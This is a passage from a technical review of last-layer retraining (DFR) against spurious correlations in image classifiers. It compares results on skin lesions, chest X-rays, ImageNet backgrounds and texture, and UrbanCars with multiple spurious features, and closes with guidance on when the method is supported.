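| Living17 (animals) | unseen | 27.7% | 31.4% | 26.3% |

The refit gives a large gain on two of the eight datasets. On CheXpert, one of the two, nearly all of the gain comes from balancing the labels, since training the whole network on balanced labels does almost as well. On five of the other six, the refit scores slightly below ordinary training, and on the sixth, NICO++, its 3-point gain is smaller than the spread between runs.

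### Medical images

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applies DFR with group labels to classifying skin lesions as malignant or benign in photographs from the ISIC archive. Coloured patches stuck to the skin appear in 46% of the benign training images and none of the malignant ones. To create the missing group of malignant images with patches, the researchers pasted patches onto 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images. Their validation set had 60 images from each of the four groups.

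| Group | Ordinary training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| All test images | 90.1% | 87.4% |

Le and colleagues highlight the 21-point gain on malignant lesions without a patch, which were the worst group before the refit. After it, the worst group was benign lesions without a patch, so worst-group accuracy as usually defined rose by 13 points, from 64.4% to 77.7%.

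The patch probably didn't cause the original errors. A network that used patches as a sign of a benign lesion should have recognised malignant lesions less often when a patch was present, but the ordinary network recognised them equally often with and without one. A likelier cause is that only 12% of the training images are malignant. If so, balancing the labels alone might have brought much of the gain.

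After the refit, patched images are easier to classify than unpatched ones for both labels. One possible reason is that the patches on malignant lesions are pasted and those on benign lesions are real. The new final layer may have learned to distinguish pasted patches from real ones, which would be a new shortcut that the experiment introduced.

Le and colleagues also looked at which features the refit kept. The refit set 96% of the final layer's weights to zero on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds. Some of the discarded features responded mainly to patches or to the edges of the image. Some of the retained features responded only to the lesion, but others switched from the lesion to the patch when there was one. Heat maps of the image regions behind a prediction still highlighted the patch in some cases.

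They infer that DFR remains susceptible to the spurious feature, either because logistic regression fails to pick out the clean features or because the backbone has too few of them. Their evidence is maps for a few example images, and they accept that such maps can be inaccurate. Other weights may also cancel a mixed feature's response to the patch, as with the entangled features discussed earlier.

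The fall in accuracy on benign lesions leads to more false alarms. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 lesions without patches, of which 117 are malignant, the same share as in the training data. At the accuracies in the table, the ordinary network misses 42 cancers and raises 50 false alarms, while the refitted one misses 17 and raises 197. Its *precision*, the share of its "malignant" predictions that are correct, falls from 60% to 34%. Yang and colleagues found the same tradeoff across their models, where higher worst-group accuracy tended to come with lower precision on the worst class. Whether the refit is worthwhile depends on how the harm of a missed cancer compares with that of a needless biopsy. A clinic could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for a "malignant" prediction after the refit, at the risk of missing more cancers.

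*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026), a more recent benchmark, compares methods that train the whole network and does not test last-layer retraining. The methods include oversampling the rare groups and adding penalties that push information about the spurious feature into a separate part of the feature vector. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert images, with the patient's sex matching the label in 95% of the training images. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%.

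When Müller and Berens reversed the correlation at test time on X-rays, ordinary training scored 46%, oversampling 84%, and oversampling with the best of the penalties 85%. On retinal scans with artificial image noise as the spurious feature, the scores were 74%, 90% and 98%. Rebalancing therefore accounted for almost all of the improvement on the X-rays, but on the retinal scans it left another 8 points to be gained from better features. Their networks compress each image into four numbers, two of them for the diagnosis, so these results are weak evidence of how a refit performs when it can choose among 2,048 features.

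### Backgrounds and texture in ImageNet

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a refit can reduce reliance on backgrounds in ordinary photographs if the reweighting set contains changed backgrounds, although the ImageNetBG result above might suggest otherwise. They used ImageNet-9, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and has 45,000 training images. In a companion set, each object appears on a randomly chosen background, so the background carries no information about the class and nobody has to label it.

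The experiment used a frozen ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with a new final layer fitted to the original images, the mixed images, or equal numbers of both. The layer fitted to original images scored 92% on objects against plain black but 86% on objects with random backgrounds. With more mixed images in the refit, accuracy improved significantly on random backgrounds, black backgrounds and backgrounds taken from paintings. Including the original images largely preserved accuracy on ordinary photos. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of the objects, the gain was small even with all 45,000 images, as expected if the background is not the main difficulty.

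The refit did less to change networks' preference for texture over shape. This preference is tested with images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. A network's *shape bias* is the share of these images that it classifies by shape. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the final layer on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with the photos repainted so that texture no longer indicates the class, and compared the result with networks trained from scratch.

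| What trains on the images | Images | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% | 39.8% |
| Whole network | Stylized | 81.4% | 60.3% | 38.1% |
| Whole network | both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 45.7% |
| Final layer only | Stylized | 34.0% | 65.1% | 36.7% |
| Final layer only | both | 30.6% | 74.5% | 40.7% |

Refitting on stylized images raises shape bias by 12.6 points and lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 10.9. Training the whole network on stylized images raises shape bias by 60 points and lowers accuracy by 15.7. The refit therefore gains about a fifth as much shape bias while losing over two thirds as much accuracy. Refitting on stylized and ordinary images together gives a better tradeoff, adding 9.2 points of shape bias and losing 1.5 points of accuracy, but full training on the same images does at least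 as well on every measure in the table.

The refit had 1.2 million images, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the gap. The frozen features seem to be the limit. However, Kirichenko and colleagues note that a network trained on both sets and then fine-tuned on ImageNet beat the ordinary network on original, corrupted and artistic images, despite a shape bias of only 20.5%. They suggest that it had learned better shape features and that its final layer gave more weight to texture. If so, shape bias is a poor measure of what a backbone has learned, though their refit shows that changing the final layer has only a limited effect on shape bias.

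### Several spurious features at once

A photograph can contain a misleading background, texture and neighbouring object at once. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to study such cases. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background (such as an alley or a forest road) and the nearby object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) each independently match the label in 95% of the training images, so both match in 90.25%, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

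Correcting for one spurious feature can make the other more harmful. This can happen when a second spurious feature is added to the earlier two-feature example. The core feature is right 90% of the time and has a weight of 2.20, while the background and the object each have a weight of 2.94. Balancing the refitting data by background alone removes the background's weight and leaves the other two weights unchanged.

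| Group | Ordinary training | Balanced by background | Balanced by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both usual | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Unusual background | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Unusual object | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Both unusual | 0% | 0% | 90% |

When only the object is unusual, the ordinary classifier's background and object weights cancel, so the core feature determines the prediction. Removing the background's weight lets the object outweigh the core feature. Worst-group accuracy doesn't reflect this damage because it is zero both before and after the refit.

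Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proved a general version of this for a linear model trained on images in which edits have randomised some of the spurious features. Let $s_c$ be the core feature's contribution to the score, $s_j$ that of spurious feature $j$, and $U$ the set of spurious features that remain uncorrected. When the core feature is right but every feature in $U$ is misleading, the score for the correct label is

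$$s_c-\sum_{j\in U}s_j.$$

Correcting another feature removes a term from the sum, so the worst case can only improve. However, a group in which feature $j$ pointed to the right label loses $s_j$ from its score, and it becomes misclassified if that score was positive but no larger than $s_j$. The classifier gets every group right once $s_c$ exceeds the sum, so correcting every spurious feature may not be necessary. In simulations where only half of the training images were edited, 35% of the predicted failures occurred, which suggests that a partial correction does less collateral harm.

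Li and colleagues observed the effect in real networks. The table shows how far accuracy falls below its average on the training mix when one or both features are unusual.

| Labels that DFR used | Average on training mix | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background | 97.4% | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
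| Object | 97.4% | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| Both | 89.7% | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |

DFR widened the gap for the unlabelled feature by 2 to 4 points. Group DRO with only background labels widened the object gap far more, to 26.9 points, but it also reduced the background gap more than DFR did, nearly closing it.

Even with labels for both features, DFR averaged only 44.5% on images where both were unusual, compared with 75.2% for Group DRO. DFR may have had too little data for refitting. Li and colleagues list it as using labels on the training set, which has 4,000 images per class according to the supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023). The rarest group therefore has about ten images, and a balanced subset would have about 80 in all. In the experiments described earlier, Deng and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 78.1% from DFR on the same benchmark, so the method can score higher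 than 44.5%.

This scarcity gets worse quickly as the number of spurious features grows. With $k$ binary spurious features, each label is divided into $2^k$ groups. If each feature matches the label 95% of the time, independently of the others, the rarest group makes up $0.05^k$ of the examples with its label.

| Spurious features | Groups, with two labels | Images of one label to search for 100 of its rarest group |
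|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 8 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 16 | 800,000 |

A linear final layer may not need images of every combination of features. In the three-feature example, the retraining set could consist of equal numbers of images where only the background is unusual and images where only the object is unusual. Each of these two features then matches the label half the time, and logistic regression with any penalty on the weights gives both a weight of zero, even though no image has both features unusual. This depends on the two features contributing separately to the score, which real features may not do.

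Inferring the groups from a network's errors is also harder with two spurious features. After one epoch of ordinary training on UrbanCars, the network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of balanced validation images and the object in 61%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. JTT reduced the background gap and widened the object gap when it used errors from the first epoch, and did the reverse when it used errors from the second. Refitting the final layer on high-loss examples carries the same risk, although EVaLS, which uses the loss of a fully trained network, still did well on UrbanCars.

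### An ensemble of final layers

Li and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, needs no labels for spurious features, but an engineer must know what kinds exist and choose an image edit that disrupts each kind, such as swapping backgrounds.

1. Fit a separate final layer to the images produced by each edit, and one to the originals, all on a shared backbone.
2. Fit one more layer to recognise which edit, if any, an image has undergone.
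3. For a new image, use that layer's output to weight the scores of the others.

On UrbanCars, where the backbone was also trained, the gap for images with both features unusual shrank from 69.2 points to 5.9. An ImageNet experiment tested last-layer retraining more directly by keeping the backbone, a ResNet-50, frozen. Li and colleagues had found that many training photos of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and that adding a similar watermark to other images made networks more likely to predict "carton". In the table, the second column gives the loss in overall accuracy when every image has a watermark, and the third gives the gain in accuracy on cartons. Smaller numbers are better throughout.

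| Images for the final layer | Loss from watermark | Gain on cartons | Loss on stylized images | Loss from mixed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Changed texture | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Changed background | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| Added watermark | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| All edits, one layer | 6.7 | 18 | 66.8 | 5.1 |
| All edits, ensemble | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

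The ensemble improves every column and lowers ordinary ImageNet accuracy by only 0.1 points. The harm from single edits is slight. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a change from 30 to 36 on cartons is three images, and the other increases are about half a point or less. The table shows more clearly that fixing one spurious feature does little for the rest. A 61-point loss on stylized images remains, which again suggests that the final layer has limited control over texture.

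### Newer architectures

Most of the results so far come from ResNet-50 and BERT. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiments with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Refitting raised its shape bias and its accuracy on corrupted images but did not help on artistic renditions. Li and colleagues applied their ensemble to a vision transformer that had learned by filling in hidden parts of images. The ensemble reduced the accuracy gain from adding a watermark to images of cartons from 24 points to 6, and the accuracy drop on stylized images from 65.2 points to 58.8. Ordinary accuracy stayed almost the same.

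Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, tested DFR on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer and averaged the results. DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 89.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 66.2% on UrbanCars, where the ensemble of final layers reached 72.1%. They also compared each classifier's predictions for the same image with and without the spurious feature. On Waterbirds, DFR scored 0.61 and ordinary training 0.89, where 0 means the feature has no remaining influence. Their own method, which edits the features partway through the network, scored 0.14 and had a worst-group accuracy of 93.8%. Unlike DFR, it needs a mask marking the spurious feature in every test image.

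Pretraining on collections larger than the standard ImageNet also consistently improved worst-group accuracy in tests by Yang and colleagues, while replacing ResNets with vision transformers gave mixed results. But scale alone doesn't remove spurious features. CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, still gained 12 to 16 points on cartons when Li and colleagues added the watermark, and they found watermarked cartons in one of its training collections. They tested CLIP without any refit, so their result doesn't show whether a new final layer would solve the problem.

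The text evidence above covers BERT and similar models that assign one of a few labels. It doesn't extend to large language models that write free text, where the final layer scores tens of thousands of word fragments and there is no small set of groups to balance. The nearest equivalent would be a linear classifier on such a model's features, and its success would depend on what those features contain. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists as an open problem how to mitigate spurious features in models that are pretrained and then fine-tuned.

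### Where the evidence supports using it

There is a good case for deploying the refit on an image classifier with a fixed set of labels, a pretrained backbone and one known spurious feature that people can label or edit out. For example, a company that sorts product photos taken against different backgrounds could paste the products onto random backgrounds, refit the final layer, and check the result on real photos with unusual combinations of product and background.

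The evidence for medical diagnosis is much thinner. The skin-lesion study used 60 images per group for refitting and had to create one of the groups artificially. On X-rays, most of the broader gains came from balancing the labels. A hospital should compare DFR with a class-balanced refit, test both on naturally occurring examples of every group, and count false alarms at the disease's real frequency.

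There is also little support for relying on the refit when several spurious features are present and only some have labels, or when deployment will include backgrounds, scanners or patient groups missing from the reweighting set. In the first case, the developer should at least report accuracy for each unusual feature as well as for the worst group.
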